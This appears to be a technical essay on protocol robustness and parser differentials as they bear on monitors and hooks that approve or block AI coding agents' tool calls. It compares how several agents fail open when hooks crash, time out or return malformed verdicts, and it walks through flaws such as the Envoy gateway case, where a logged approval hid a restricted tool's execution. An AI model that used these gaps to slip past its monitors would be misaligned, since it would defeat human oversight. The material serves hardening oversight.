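JSON was one of Thomson's examples. Its original internet specification left out details about Unicode, numbers and repeated fields, and parsers came to handle them differently. A revision described the subset on which parsers agreed but didn't fix the gaps. A stricter format called I-JSON banned the troublesome parts, but few parsers implemented it. Many agents and monitors exchange verdicts in JSON, so they inherit some of these problems.

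### How a tolerated mistake becomes the standard

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) appeared in its final version in June 2023 as RFC 9413, in the numbered series that contains the internet's standards. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, published it. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", and the document records concerns about how widely the advice applies.

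Its central claim is that tolerance feeds on itself. An invented case with verdicts shows the steps:

1. A specification says that a monitor must refuse an action with the word "deny". The author of a popular hook writes "denied" instead.
2. The main runtime accepts both words, because its developers don't want to lose that hook's users. The hook's author sees no error and changes nothing.
3. Other authors copy the hook, and soon many of them send "denied".
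4. A second company builds a runtime. Its developers follow the specification and find that popular hooks don't work, so they accept "denied" too.
5. The specification still says "deny", but a developer who relies on it alone will build a runtime that fails with real hooks.

For most protocols, the last step means a lost connection. If the new runtime in this example fails open, it means lost refusals.

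Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A client opens a connection with a message that can end in a list of extensions, in any order. Some widely deployed servers were too strict and dropped the connection if the last extension was empty, although the standard allowed it to be empty. Clients had to learn about the bug and put a non-empty extension last. If everyone works around a wrongful refusal, it can become entrenched as easily as a wrongful acceptance.

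Thomson and Schinazi infer from such cases that a protocol tends to settle in one of two stable states. If most existing programs enforce the specification, new ones must comply before anyone can use them, so most programs stay compliant. If most existing programs tolerate an error, new ones have to tolerate it too. On this account, early decisions matter a great deal because the first programs determine what later ones must handle. Formats for agent verdicts are still new, so strictness is easier to adopt now than it is likely to be later.

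The evidence for this comes from examples and the experience of people who maintain protocols. Thomson and Schinazi don't count how often tolerated errors become permanent or how often they disappear harmlessly.

### What survives of the principle

RFC 9413 divides robustness into three parts. The first two are recovering from defects, whether the software's own or other people's, without abandoning unrelated work, and withstanding input that an attacker has designed to cause harm. Thomson and Schinazi still expect software to do both. The third is tolerating input that the specification didn't prepare the receiver for, especially by guessing what the sender intended, and they no longer consider this good practice in all cases.

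They attach several conditions to strictness. It suits only software that people can update, because an error message is useless to someone who can't install a fix. The specification has to support the refusal, or developers may split into camps or add workarounds. Enough programs must perform the strict check for new ones to run into it. The error must also reach someone who can act on it, preferably as an explicit message to whoever caused it. If a change will exclude existing software, they advise first finding out how much software it will affect and planning a migration.

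Agent runtimes meet most of these conditions better than old network equipment does, because vendors update them often and a person at the keyboard can read an error. Vendors are most likely to fall short on giving warning before they reject input they used to accept, as when a Cursor update began rejecting empty answers. When an agent runs unattended, its errors also need another way to reach a person.

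The document's most useful example for verdicts is BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Networks sometimes pass on information from their neighbours without checking all of it, so a malformed announcement may come from a neighbour that didn't create the fault. The 2006 standard required the receiver to reset the whole session with that neighbour, discarding every route learned from it. Many operators instead used equipment that treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and in 2015 the IETF turned that practice into precise rules.

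Under the newer rules, the receiver still refuses the bad announcement but can usually keep the session open. A runtime that blocks one tool call after an unreadable verdict does something similar, while one that ends the agent's session resembles the 2006 rule. Operators ignored that rule because of the disruption it caused, and users of an agent can switch off a monitor for the same reason.

### Why halting failed on the web

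XML is a text format that marks up data with named tags. In 1997, the group designing it argued over what a program should do with a document that breaks the basic syntax. One camp, which called itself the Draconians, wanted every such error to be fatal. The other, the Tolerants, wanted programs to behave more like web browsers. The Draconians won by seven votes to four, according to *DraconianErrorHandling*, an archived wiki page from W3C, the consortium that standardized XML.

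Under the resulting rule, which Cowan quotes, a program that meets a fatal error may look for further errors and report them, but it "MUST NOT continue normal processing". Some opponents were unpersuaded. Sperberg-McQueen accepted that damaged data is worse than useless to some applications, but replied that others can use it, which he saw as a reason against a blanket ban. James Clark, the group's technical lead, planned to keep offering users the choice even if the standard forbade it.

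The rule reached web pages through XHTML, a version of the web's page format HTML rewritten in XML. The difference shows in a line whose tags close in the wrong order:

```html
<b>one <i>two</b> three</i>
```

The first tag starts bold text and the second starts italics, but the author closes the bold before the italics. An XML parser stops at `</b>`, and the reader may see an error instead of the page. A browser that follows the current HTML standard shows "one" in bold, "two" in bold italics and "three" in italics.

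Older browsers also displayed invalid pages, but each repaired them differently, so the same page could look different in different browsers. Ian Hickson, who later edited the HTML standard, argued in 2004 that authors would write invalid pages whatever the rules said. If the specification didn't define how to handle those pages, the dominant browser's behavior would become the de facto standard. A specification should therefore state what authors must not do and what browsers must do when authors do it anyway.

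Hickson's approach won. W3C announced in *XHTML 2 Working Group Expected to Stop Work End of 2009* that it would let the charter for the next version of XHTML expire and move resources to HTML 5, the version with a fully specified parser. Mark Pilgrim, a prominent critic, had declared in 2004 that XML on the web had failed.

This was a messy experiment, though. Pilgrim partly blamed buggy software and a poor fit with other web standards, and allowed that strictness might have worked without those problems. Browsers also never applied the rule to many pages. In *An Unofficial Q&A about the Discontinuation of the XHTML2 WG*, Henri Sivonen, who was paid to work on HTML 5, distinguishes XHTML that servers labelled as XML from XHTML they labelled as ordinary HTML, which browsers read with their tolerant parsers. Internet Explorer, the most popular browser for most of this period, couldn't display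 XHTML labelled as XML until 2011.

When a browser refused to display a malformed page, the reader couldn't correct the author's mistake, so they had an incentive to switch to a browser that displayed the page. Few people will defend a rule that halts on errors under those conditions. A developer whose own hook is broken is in a better position because they can often fix the error they see. An employee whose company installed the hook may be closer to the reader's position.

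A wrong repair can also do more harm in an agent than in a browser, because a badly repaired verdict can let the agent delete files, while a badly repaired web page usually looks odd. Browsers' practice of showing something even when the input is broken therefore doesn't carry over to permissions.

Early users of XML credited its harsh rule of halting on errors for making their programs agree with each other. In *Smothered in Hats*, Berjon attributes that agreement to well-defined processing, which HTML later achieved without halting. HTML and XML parsers both give a predictable result for any input, though an XML parser's result is sometimes no output. A verdict format could get the same benefit by specifying what happens after every kind of bad reply. It could specify, for example, that the runtime blocks the call when a reply is unreadable.

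### Extra fields and unknown decisions

A message can be correct but newer than the program that reads it. Thomson and Schinazi treat this case separately from the robustness principle. A good protocol specifies in advance how receivers should handle fields and values that don't exist yet, so they don't have to guess.

Certificates have one of the clearest rules for handling unrecognized data. An X.509 certificate is a signed file that ties a name, such as a website's, to a cryptographic key. It can carry extensions, each of which the issuer marks as critical or non-critical. Under RFC 5280, the internet's 2008 standard for certificates, a program must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognize a critical extension or can't process its contents. The program may ignore a non-critical extension it doesn't recognize.

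The issuer sets the mark because a program that doesn't recognize an extension can't determine whether ignoring it is safe. One extension gives the location of more information about the issuer, and a program that ignores it loses a convenience. Another, called name constraints, limits the websites for which an authority may issue certificates. A program that ignores this one may accept certificates the limit was meant to forbid, so RFC 5280 requires issuers to mark it critical.

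Some widely used software didn't support name constraints, so under that rule it would have rejected otherwise good certificates that marked the extension critical. The industry's requirements for certificate authorities therefore allowed them to leave the extension non-critical for the time being. Software that understood the limit enforced it, and the rest ignored it.

TLS had the opposite problem. A client opens a connection by listing the encryption methods and extensions it supports, and the server is supposed to ignore any it doesn't know. Some servers failed when they received an unknown value, but their developers didn't notice because no client was sending any yet. By the time clients began sending new values, the faulty servers were widely deployed.

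GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), which David Benjamin described in RFC 8701 in 2020, deals with this by sending unknown values all the time. The standard reserves values that will never mean anything, and clients mix some of them into their lists at random. A correct server ignores them, and one that can't handle them fails while its author is still testing it. This resembles the early, visible failure that Thomson wanted, except that it exposes receivers that are too strict.

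However, GREASE doesn't require tolerance everywhere. The server selects one encryption method from the client's list, and if it selects a GREASE value, the client must end the connection. The server can safely skip an unknown item in the list and choose another, but the client has no agreed way to continue after an unknown selection.

Verdicts contain both kinds of value. Suppose a runtime that knows only "allow" and "deny" receives these three replies from newer monitors:

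```text
{ "decision": "allow", "monitor_version": "2.1" }
{ "decision": "allow", "valid_for_seconds": 30 }
{ "decision": "escalate" }
```

The runtime doesn't recognize the extra field in the first reply but can safely ignore it, following the usual internet rule for optional fields. Rejecting the reply would block an approved action for no benefit. If runtimes rejected every reply with an unfamiliar field, monitors could never add even a version number without breaking older runtimes.

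The second reply looks the same to the runtime, but ignoring its extra field turns a thirty-second approval into one with no time limit. As in the rule for critical extensions, a field that narrows an approval needs a mark that makes older runtimes reject the reply if they don't recognize the field. Without such a mark, a runtime must either ignore every unknown field or reject every reply that contains one. The choice matters much less when the decision is "deny", because blocking the call will not exceed the monitor's permission, whatever the extra field means.

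In the third reply, the unknown value is the decision itself, which corresponds to the server's selection in TLS, so the runtime should not run the action. Blocking the action is compatible with the IETF's 1989 rule that an unknown code must not cause a failure, because the runtime can block one call, report the unknown value and keep working.

Blocking on unknown decisions makes new ones harder to introduce, since an older runtime will block every action for which a monitor returns a new decision. TLS largely avoids this problem because the client lists what it supports before the server chooses.

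## Security flaws caused by two programs reading one message differently

Ignoring an unfamiliar field is harmless only if every other program that reads the message ignores it too. This is hard to guarantee for agents, because a tool call may pass through a gateway, a monitor and a tool server, which are often written in different languages and use different parsers. A parser differential occurs when two of these programs interpret the same bytes differently.

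It becomes a security flaw when one program checks the message and another acts on it. Write $C(b)$ for the checker's reading of the bytes $b$, $E(b)$ for the reading of the program that carries out the action, and $P$ for the policy. The flaw requires a message for which

$$P(C(b)) = \text{allow} \quad \text{but} \quad P(E(b)) = \text{deny}$$

Testing either program alone may reveal nothing wrong, because the checker applies the correct policy to its reading of the message and the other program correctly carries out its own reading. The disagreement is harmless if the readings differ only in a comment that is irrelevant to the policy.

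Ali and colleagues think the earliest documented case may date from 2010. In that case, a certificate authority read a certificate request one way and signed it, but the software that later relied on the certificate read it differently.

### Two ways to unpack an Android app

An Android app arrives as an APK file, a ZIP archive that contains the app's files and its developer's digital signature. The phone checks the files against the signature before installing the app. In February 2013, Bluebox Security told Google that an attacker could alter a signed app and still pass this check. Bluebox later publicized the flaw as the "Master Key".

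In *Subverting Android package verification*, Edge (2013) traced the flaw to Android accepting archives that contain two files with the same name. The signature verifier used the second file, while the app used the first. The verifier therefore approved the developer's original file, and the phone ran the other one. According to LangSec's mission statement, the two readings came from separate unzipping programs, one in Java for the verifier and one in C++ for the installer.

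NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Android versions 1.6 through 4.2 as affected. Krebs on Security (2013) reported Bluebox's estimate that nearly 900 million devices had the flaw, which is not a count of devices attacked. Edge reports that Google began blocking apps with duplicate file names from its own store and found none there, so the flaw mainly endangered people who installed apps from elsewhere. Symantec soon found the first malicious examples, altered versions of two apps for booking doctors' appointments, on marketplaces in China.

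Google's Android patch, *Remove support for duplicate file entries*, makes the Java library stop with an error when a file name appears twice, instead of choosing one of the files. Google had committed the four-line fix internally by 18 February, but in July Edge knew of only one phone model, the Galaxy S4, that had received it.

The patch also removed only one difference between the programs. Another flaw arose because they read the length of a file name differently, and a third because they differed on whether a number giving a file's position could be negative. In December 2013, *Unify zipfile implementations* (Kamath, 2013) began a broader repair by moving ZIP handling into a standalone library. The new library rejects duplicate names and checks the sizes in the archive's index against those stored beside each file. Programs that share the library will also handle unusual cases the same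 way, including those that nobody has tested.

Apple's iOS had a similar problem with XML. Ali and colleagues report that it used at least four XML parsers, three of which disagreed about where a slightly malformed comment began and ended. Apps list their entitlements, or special permissions, in an XML file, so an attacker could write entitlements that one parser skipped as a comment and another treated as real. Ali and colleagues, like Momot and colleagues, recommend deriving every parser from one grammar, which helps when the programs can't share code.

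### What the JSON standard leaves open

RFC 8259, the internet's 2017 standard for JSON, says that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". In the IETF's vocabulary, "should" is weaker than "must" and leaves room for exceptions. An object with a repeated name is therefore discouraged but still counts as JSON, and the standard warns that software may handle it unpredictably. For example:

```json
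{ "room": "Blue", "room": "Green" }
```

Many parsers keep only the last value, Green. Others keep Blue, return both values or reject the object, and the standard forbids none of these. If one program reads Blue and confirms that the room is free, but another reads Green and books that room, the guest gets a room that neither program checked.

Schema validation often can't catch this because validators usually examine the object after a parser has built it, and by then the parser may have dropped one of the two values.

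CouchDB, a database that stores records as JSON, contained two parsers that could read the same record differently. Each user has a record with a list of roles, which determine what the user may do, and ordinary users must not choose their own. If a new record contained two lists of roles, CouchDB checked the last one but later took the user's privileges from the first, so an ordinary user could become an administrator. Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) rates the flaw as critical and says that it affected every version.

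The Apache CouchDB team explained the cause in a message to its users. The main database is written in Erlang, where CouchDB represents a JSON object as a list of pairs. Such a list can hold the same name twice, and CouchDB's lookup functions returned the first match. The check on new records ran in JavaScript, whose specification requires keeping the last value. Combined with a separate flaw that let administrators choose programs for the server to run, this mismatch gave people without an account control of a command shell on some installations.

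The CouchDB team released the fixed versions a week before publishing the details. npm, which runs a large registry of JavaScript packages on CouchDB, updated after a private warning that the problem was serious.

The team fixed the flaw by changing the Erlang parser to keep the last value too. Both parsers now read an ambiguous record the same way, but they still accept it, whereas Android's patch rejects ambiguous input. Accepting these records probably disrupts fewer existing users, but it leaves other software exposed, because a proxy that keeps the first value would now disagree with both of CouchDB's parsers.

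### Where one web request ends

Programs can also disagree about where a message ends. This disagreement causes HTTP request smuggling, which researchers at the security company Watchfire described in 2005.

Large websites usually put a proxy in front of their servers. The proxy may send requests from many visitors over one connection, one after another, so both the proxy and the server must work out where each request ends. HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's main protocol, offers two ways to mark the end of a request's body. A Content-Length header gives the body's size in bytes, while chunked transfer encoding sends the body in pieces, each labeled with its size.

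If a request uses both methods of marking where it ends and they conflict, the proxy may follow one and the server the other. The server then treats some bytes as the start of a new request, while the proxy treats them as the end of the previous one. The proxy never checks the new request, which may therefore reach pages the proxy was supposed to protect. The server can also join the leftover bytes to another visitor's request.

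When a request has both a Content-Length header and chunked encoding, RFC 9112, the 2022 standard for HTTP/1.1, gives chunked encoding priority. A server may reject such a request. If it answers the request, it must then close the connection, so that leftover bytes can't become part of a later request if some program misreads the length. A proxy that forwards the request must first remove the Content-Length header, so the next program has only one length to read.

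HTTP/2 avoids the original ambiguity by giving each piece of a message an explicit length. But many proxies translate HTTP/2 requests into HTTP/1.1 for older servers, and a careless translation can bring the ambiguity back.

### Letter case in agent messages

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, uses JSON-RPC, a JSON format with exact, case-sensitive field names. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), the protocol's library for the Go programming language used Go's standard JSON parser, which ignores case when matching field names. This flaw, CVE-2026-27896, meant the library would accept "Method" where the protocol requires "method".

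Such leniency is convenient and seldom harmful when a program reads its own configuration file. In an agent, however, a proxy that looked for exact field names might have missed a field that the Go library then acted on. According to the advisory, the protocol's TypeScript and Python libraries would have rejected the same messages. Version 1.3.1 of the Go library fixed the flaw in February 2026 by replacing the standard parser with a case-sensitive one.

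Three weeks later, GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON in github.com/modelcontextprotocol/go-sdk* (2026) reported that the replacement parser ignored an invisible character and so treated some different names as the same. If a message contained two such names, the later value replaced the earlier one. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.4.1 by adopting a corrected release of the parser.

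The maintainers fixed a known parsing disagreement by switching to a parser that had another one they didn't know about. GitHub rated the new flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for the old one. No algorithm can decide for arbitrary formats whether two parsers agree, so maintainers depend heavily on testing. A test suite that covered only letter case would have missed the new flaw.

### A gateway that rewrote approved calls

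Envoy AI Gateway routes messages between agents and the servers that provide their tools. GitHub Advisory Database's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a flaw that arose when another program checked a tool call before the gateway received it. The checker followed the specification and ignored any field whose name had the wrong letter case. The gateway parsed messages more leniently, so it could take a value from such a field, put it in a new message under the correct field name, and send that message to the tool server.

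The server received a valid message, so even a strict parser there would have accepted it. In a demonstration by Doyensec, the security company that investigated the flaw, the checker logged that it had allowed a harmless tool while the server ran a restricted one, so anyone who later audited the log would have seen an ordinary approval.

The advisory recommends case-sensitive parsing. It also recommends that the gateway reject unknown fields in the parts of a message reserved for the protocol, and rewrite messages only when they need changes. Envoy's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.6.0, and the advisory appeared in May 2026.

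The usual internet rule is to ignore unknown optional fields, but this is safe only when the checker and the gateway ignore the same ones. Rejecting unknown fields seems to conflict with that rule. A reasonable compromise is to reject them only in reserved parts of the message, so that monitors and tools can still add new information elsewhere.

These advisories show that the flaws existed in particular versions of widely available software, but not how many agents were exposed. An attack on the Go library would need a strict checker in front of the lenient parser, and the advisories don't count the systems set up that way. All three draw on work by Doyensec and concern lenient JSON parsing in Go programs, so they are closer to one line of investigation than to three independent discoveries. Nobody publishes an advisory when two parsers agree, so these three can't show how often parsers disagree.

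The evidence of actual attacks is weaker than for Android. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation of the case-matching flaw. But CISA made the assessment on the day GitHub published its advisory, so it doesn't cover any later attacks.

Severity scores don't settle the matter either, because a parser differential is hard to score in isolation. The harm depends on which programs sit on each side of the parser. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) gives the case-matching flaw 9.1, while GitHub gives it 7.0. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) gives the Envoy flaw only 3.7, although Doyensec had shown a restricted tool running.

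### When nothing fails

Failing closed would not have stopped the Envoy flaw. The checker returned a clear approval on time, and each later program accepted the message it received, so no error occurred that would have triggered a block.

Strict parsing can turn some of these hidden disagreements into visible errors. Once Android's Java library rejected duplicate names, it no longer mattered which copy the installer would have chosen. A monitor can likewise refuse to evaluate a request that contains a repeated field. However, if it does so by exiting with an error, a fail-open runtime will run the request anyway.

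The risk can also depend on whether a policy lists what is forbidden or what is permitted. Ali and colleagues describe a Thales communications module that checked requested file paths against a list of forbidden ones. A forbidden path written in an unusual way matched nothing on the list, but the module then treated it as the forbidden path. A list of permitted paths would have been safer, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A list of permitted tools would not have helped in the Envoy case, because the checker read a permitted tool name.

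A monitor's verdict can be ambiguous in the same way as a request. If the monitor's reply contains two decision fields with the same name, its log might record one value while the runtime acts on the other. The runtime can avoid this by treating a repeated decision field as an error and blocking the action.

### Parsing once

A more general fix is to parse a message once, check the result, and pass that same result to the program that acts on it. This follows from LangSec's rule that later code should never receive the original bytes. The checker and the acting program then use the same interpretation, even if the parser interpreted the message in an unusual way.

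A reader made a similar suggestion for Android in a comment on Edge's article in 2013. The reader argued that the flaw was using something other than what the developer had signed. The phone could instead extract the signed parts, discard the original archive, check the signatures and build a new archive from the checked parts, so any extra file in the original would never reach the installer.

In an AI agent, the program that approves a tool call can read it differently from the program that runs it. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that parsing the call once and passing on the parsed result prevented this in their tests, while strict validation alone did not.

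The repair works only if the check applies to the parsed result and no later program reinterprets the call. Envoy's gateway also parsed a call and passed on the result, but it did so after the check, so it produced a message that the checker had never approved.

Avoiding different readings is easiest when the monitor is part of the runtime and can examine the runtime's parsed copy of the call in memory. A hook receives the call as text and has to parse it again. If the runtime writes that text from its own parsed copy, each field will normally appear only once, which removes the ambiguity over repeated names. The hook may still misread the call, for instance by looking for a field under the wrong name.

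Parsing once also covers only the structure that the parser recognizes. A monitor and a runtime may read the same text for a shell command, but the monitor can still misjudge what the command will do. Poll's advice to replace strings with structured data addresses this problem better than a second JSON check would.

A human approver is another reader of the message, judging what appears on the screen. Ali and colleagues discuss a comparable weakness in signed PDFs. An attacker could prepare a document so that changes made after signing altered the visible text, while some PDF viewers still reported a valid signature. Rejecting every document with unsigned later changes would prevent this, but Ali and colleagues think that may be too harsh, because people sometimes have good reason to fill in a form after someone else has approved it.

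## How coding agents treat a hook that fails or answers badly

When the hook that should judge a tool call crashes, hangs or prints something unreadable, most coding agents let the call continue unless the user changes a setting. GitHub Copilot blocks the call after a crash but not after a timeout. Some hook replies have opposite effects in two agents.

The table below covers a hook script that runs before a tool call, with all failure settings at their defaults. It is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code as of 22 November 2026, Cursor's *Hooks* as of 4 September, GitHub's documentation for Copilot as of 25 November, and Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* as of 14 August. Only Anthropic ties its failure rules to software versions. "Continues" means the hook doesn't stop the call, which may still need approval under other rules. "Not stated" means the vendor's hook documentation gives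 no rule.

| What goes wrong | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | Gemini CLI |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The hook cannot start | Continues, with an error notice | Continues | Blocks | Continues, with a warning |
| It crashes | Continues, with an error notice | Continues | Blocks | Continues, with a warning |
| It times out | Continues | Continues | Continues, with a warning | Not stated |
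| Its JSON is unreadable | Continues, with an error notice | Continues | Continues, as if the hook had printed nothing | Continues, and shows the output as a message |
| Its JSON breaks the schema | Continues, with an error notice | Not stated | Ignores unsupported fields and any output that isn't a JSON object | Not stated |
| It returns an unrecognized value | Not stated for unknown words; ignores "defer" in interactive sessions | Not stated for unknown words; accepts "ask" without enforcing it | Not stated for unknown words; blocks on "ask" if no user can answer | Not stated |
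| It exits normally and prints nothing | Continues | Not stated | Continues | Not stated |

Cursor, GitHub and Google have no separate rule for a hook that can't start. Their entries in the first row are based on the rule for scripts that end with an error code, because a shell normally returns an error code when it can't find a script.

The vendors explain hook crashes better than they explain replies that are readable but faulty. For example, GitHub and Google require a hook to give a reason with every denial, but neither states whether a denial without one still blocks the call, so a hook's author can only find out by testing.

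### Exit codes in Claude Code

A Claude Code script prints its verdict on one channel, called standard output, and its error messages on another, called standard error. The standard output and the exit code together determine what happens to the tool call:

| Standard output | Exit code 0 | Exit code 2 | Any other exit code |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A valid JSON verdict | The verdict applies | The call is blocked, even if the verdict is "allow" | The verdict applies |
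| JSON that doesn't parse or breaks the schema | Error notice, and the call continues | The call is blocked | Error notice, and the call continues |
| Plain text or nothing | Success without a decision | The call is blocked | Error notice, and the call continues |

In Claude Code, a hook's exit code 2 overrides everything else, so the call is blocked even if the script printed "allow" before exiting. The model then receives the script's error message as the reason.

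A printed verdict overrides other error codes. If a script prints a valid verdict and then exits with 1, for example, Claude Code ignores the exit code and applies the verdict. A script that prints "deny" and then fails while cleaning up therefore still blocks the call. The risk is that a script that prints "allow" before finishing its checks still approves the call if it then crashes. Anthropic advises authors to use either exit codes alone or exit code 0 with a JSON verdict.

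A hook can also return exit code 2 by accident, as Python does when it can't find the file it was told to run. For a few events, such as the one that fires when the model finishes responding, Claude Code treats exit code 2 as an ordinary error if the hook printed no verdict and its error message reports a missing file. This exception doesn't apply to tool calls, so a mistyped path to a Python hook should block every matching call. The same mistake with a shell script usually produces exit code 127, which lets the calls continue.

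Claude Code treats a hook script's output as a verdict only if it is a single JSON object with nothing around it except whitespace. It treats any other output as plain text. If a script puts its denial inside a list, the output is valid JSON, but Claude Code only writes it to the debug log. It shows no error, and the call continues.

### Settings that turn a failure into a block

Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has let users reverse the default for an individual hook by adding an `onFailure` field:

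```json
{
  "type": "command",
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["check-command.js"],
  "onFailure": "block"
}
```

Anthropic suggests a test in which the user leaves out the script and asks Claude to run `ls`, which only lists files. Claude Code should block the command and name the `onFailure` setting in its error message. Without the setting, `ls` runs.

Claude Code counts each of these as a failure:

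- The script or the program that runs it can't start.
- The script exits with a code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed a valid "allow".
- The hook exceeds its time limit.
- The hook prints JSON that doesn't parse or breaks the schema.
- A web hook's connection fails, its server returns an error status, or its reply is neither empty nor a JSON object.

With this setting, a script that prints "allow" and then crashes no longer approves the call.

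Claude Code doesn't count plain text from a script as a failure, even with `onFailure` set to "block", so some malformed denials don't stop the call. The denial with the missing quotation mark, `{"decision": "deny}`, begins and ends with a brace, so Claude Code tries to parse it, fails and blocks the call. If the script had lost the final brace instead, Claude Code would classify the reply as plain text and let the call continue. If a web hook sent the same truncated reply, Claude Code would block the call, because a web hook's reply must be a JSON object or empty.

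The field is available only for scripts and web hooks, not for hooks that call an MCP tool or consult a reviewer model. If an MCP tool reports an error or its server is disconnected, the action continues.

The field also has no effect on scripts that run in the background, or on four events that fire when an agent is about to stop, go idle or mark a task as complete. Blocking one of those events sends the model back to work, and Anthropic exempts them because the model can't repair a hook that won't run. For events that fire after a tool call, the field can't prevent anything because the tool has already run.

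Some Claude Code hooks fail closed without the setting. Developers who build applications on Anthropic's Agent SDK can register a function as a hook, and if that function times out before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call. The same rule applies to user prompts, where Anthropic explains that the function may be enforcing a policy that must not fail open.

Another exception applies on Windows computers without Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell that comes with Git for Windows. Claude Code normally runs shell scripts on Windows in Git Bash. If it can't find Git Bash, it uses PowerShell, and a failed hook can then block the tool call by default. Once the user installs Git for Windows, the same hook fails open. A hook author who needs the same behavior on every computer has to set `onFailure` explicitly.

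Cursor has a similar field called `failClosed`, which is off by default. When a user turns it on, a crash, a timeout or invalid JSON blocks the action. Cursor recommends it for security-critical hooks that run before MCP tool calls. As of September 2026, however, its cloud agents didn't support those hooks, so users couldn't follow the recommendation there. They did support `preToolUse`, the general hook that runs before any tool.

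As of 1 December 2026, Mistral AI's *Hooks* documents a third version of the setting, the `strict` option in its coding agent, Vibe. It is also off by default. It covers stray text better than Claude Code's setting because Vibe treats any output from a successful script that doesn't fit the format as a failure. But Vibe has no special rule for exit code 2, so a script that blocks calls in Claude Code or Cursor by exiting with 2 will only cause a warning in Vibe unless the user turns on `strict`.

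Vibe's strict option also leaves one kind of mistake untouched. Suppose a script misspells the name of the decision field:

```json
{ "desicion": "deny" }
```

Vibe accepts unknown fields so that newer hooks work with older versions, and it treats a missing decision as "allow". Under these rules, this reply is valid and counts as "allow", so `strict` does not reject it. Each rule is reasonable by itself. Requiring a decision field would catch the error and still let hook authors add new fields.

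### What remains after a hook fails

When a hook times out in Claude Code, the call falls back to the normal permission rules, as if the hook had printed nothing. The hook has failed open, but the call isn't automatically approved. If the rules require the user's approval for `git push`, Claude Code still asks for it. An "allow" from the hook usually skips that prompt, so the user may have to approve a call after its hook fails that would have run without a prompt if the hook had allowed it.

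The user's deny rules apply whatever a hook returns. If several hooks check the same call, a denial from one takes precedence over an approval from another, so a broken hook doesn't cancel a working one. It therefore makes sense to put fixed prohibitions in the permission rules and keep hooks for checks that need a program.

When a failed hook returns a call to the normal permission rules, the remaining protection depends on those rules. A user who has turned off most permission prompts has little protection left. GitHub gives Copilot's cloud agent every tool permission in advance, because no user is present to answer a prompt, so if a hook times out and the call returns to the normal rules, the call runs. The cloud agent runs in a temporary Linux sandbox with restricted network access, which limits the damage from a bad call, but it can still change the repository it is working on.

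Cursor says that the action proceeds, and Google says that Gemini CLI defaults to "Allow" when a hook's output isn't JSON. Neither specifies whether the user still sees an ordinary permission prompt, which matters to anyone who runs the agent with prompts turned on.

### Crashes and timeouts in Copilot

If a script that runs before a tool call exits with any code other than 0, Copilot blocks the call, even if the script has already printed "allow". Claude Code is less strict here and applies the printed verdict after every error code except 2.

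This difference can affect a single configuration file, because Copilot's command-line version also reads hooks from a repository's Claude Code settings. If a team's shared hook script prints "allow" and then exits with 1 because it can't delete a temporary file, Claude Code lets the call go ahead but Copilot blocks it.

Copilot handles timeouts differently. If a hook script runs for longer than 30 seconds, or another limit set by its author, Copilot stops it, shows a warning and returns the call to the normal permission rules. This applies even to hooks that a company's administrators have installed as policy. GitHub explains that a slow or unreachable hook "must not silently block tool calls or work".

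This distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the call goes unchecked in both cases. It makes more sense as a convenience. An agent that waits 30 seconds before each refusal is close to unusable, and a temporary network problem could cause that for a whole company at once. The word "silently" suggests that GitHub also worries about users who can't tell why their agent has stopped. But Copilot already shows a warning when it lets the call continue, and it could also show one when it blocks a call.

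Copilot's web hooks fail open after a network error, a timeout or an error status. GitHub tells users to choose between scripts and web hooks based on their security needs. A team that moves a check from a local script to a central server therefore changes what happens when the check breaks, perhaps without meaning to.

Copilot is also much more tolerant of bad text than of bad exit codes. A script may print progress messages before its verdict, each as a JSON object on its own line. Copilot removes those lines and parses the rest as one JSON document. If that fails, it acts as though the script had printed nothing. A script that prints the same denial twice therefore doesn't block the call, because two objects don't form one valid document. A progress message that spans several lines can cause the same problem, because Copilot doesn't recognize it and parses it along with the verdict.

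Microsoft's *Legacy Local hooks reference* describes an older system for running hooks in Visual Studio Code, the company's code editor. Microsoft plans to remove this system in February 2027. Under it, an exit code other than 0 or 2 produces a warning and the agent continues. Microsoft tells users to write new hooks for the Copilot system, where the same exit codes block the call. Moving existing hooks there will fix guards that had been failing open, but scripts that exit with 1 only to warn the user will start blocking calls.

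Both systems accept `timeout` and `timeoutSec`, but if a hook sets both, the older system uses `timeout` and Copilot uses `timeoutSec`. Copilot's timeouts fail open, so the limit it uses can determine whether a slow check finishes or the action proceeds without it. Microsoft advises setting only one.

### What happens to "ask"

Agents handle "ask", the verdict that refers a call to a person, less consistently than any other.

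In Cursor, the effect of an "ask" verdict depends on the type of hook. The schema for the general hook, `preToolUse`, accepts "ask", but Cursor doesn't enforce it, according to its documentation of September 2026. If this hook returned "ask" before a database change, the response would pass validation but wouldn't make Cursor consult the user. When the hook that runs before a subagent starts returns "ask", Cursor treats it as "deny". Cursor also lists "ask" as an output for its more specific hooks on shell commands and MCP calls, and notes neither exception for them.

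As of 26 May 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recognized "ask" but did not support it. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, when a hook returns "ask", Codex marks the hook as failed, reports an error and continues with the tool call. It does the same if the hook returns `"continue": false`, which in Claude Code stops the agent altogether. If an author reuses such a hook in Codex, the tool call it was meant to stop still runs.

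OpenAI chose the opposite rule for hooks that answer permission requests. These hooks run only when Codex is about to ask the user for approval, and they fail closed if they return any of three fields that OpenAI has reserved for later use. So in Codex, an unsupported reply can either block a call or let it continue, depending on which hook sent it.

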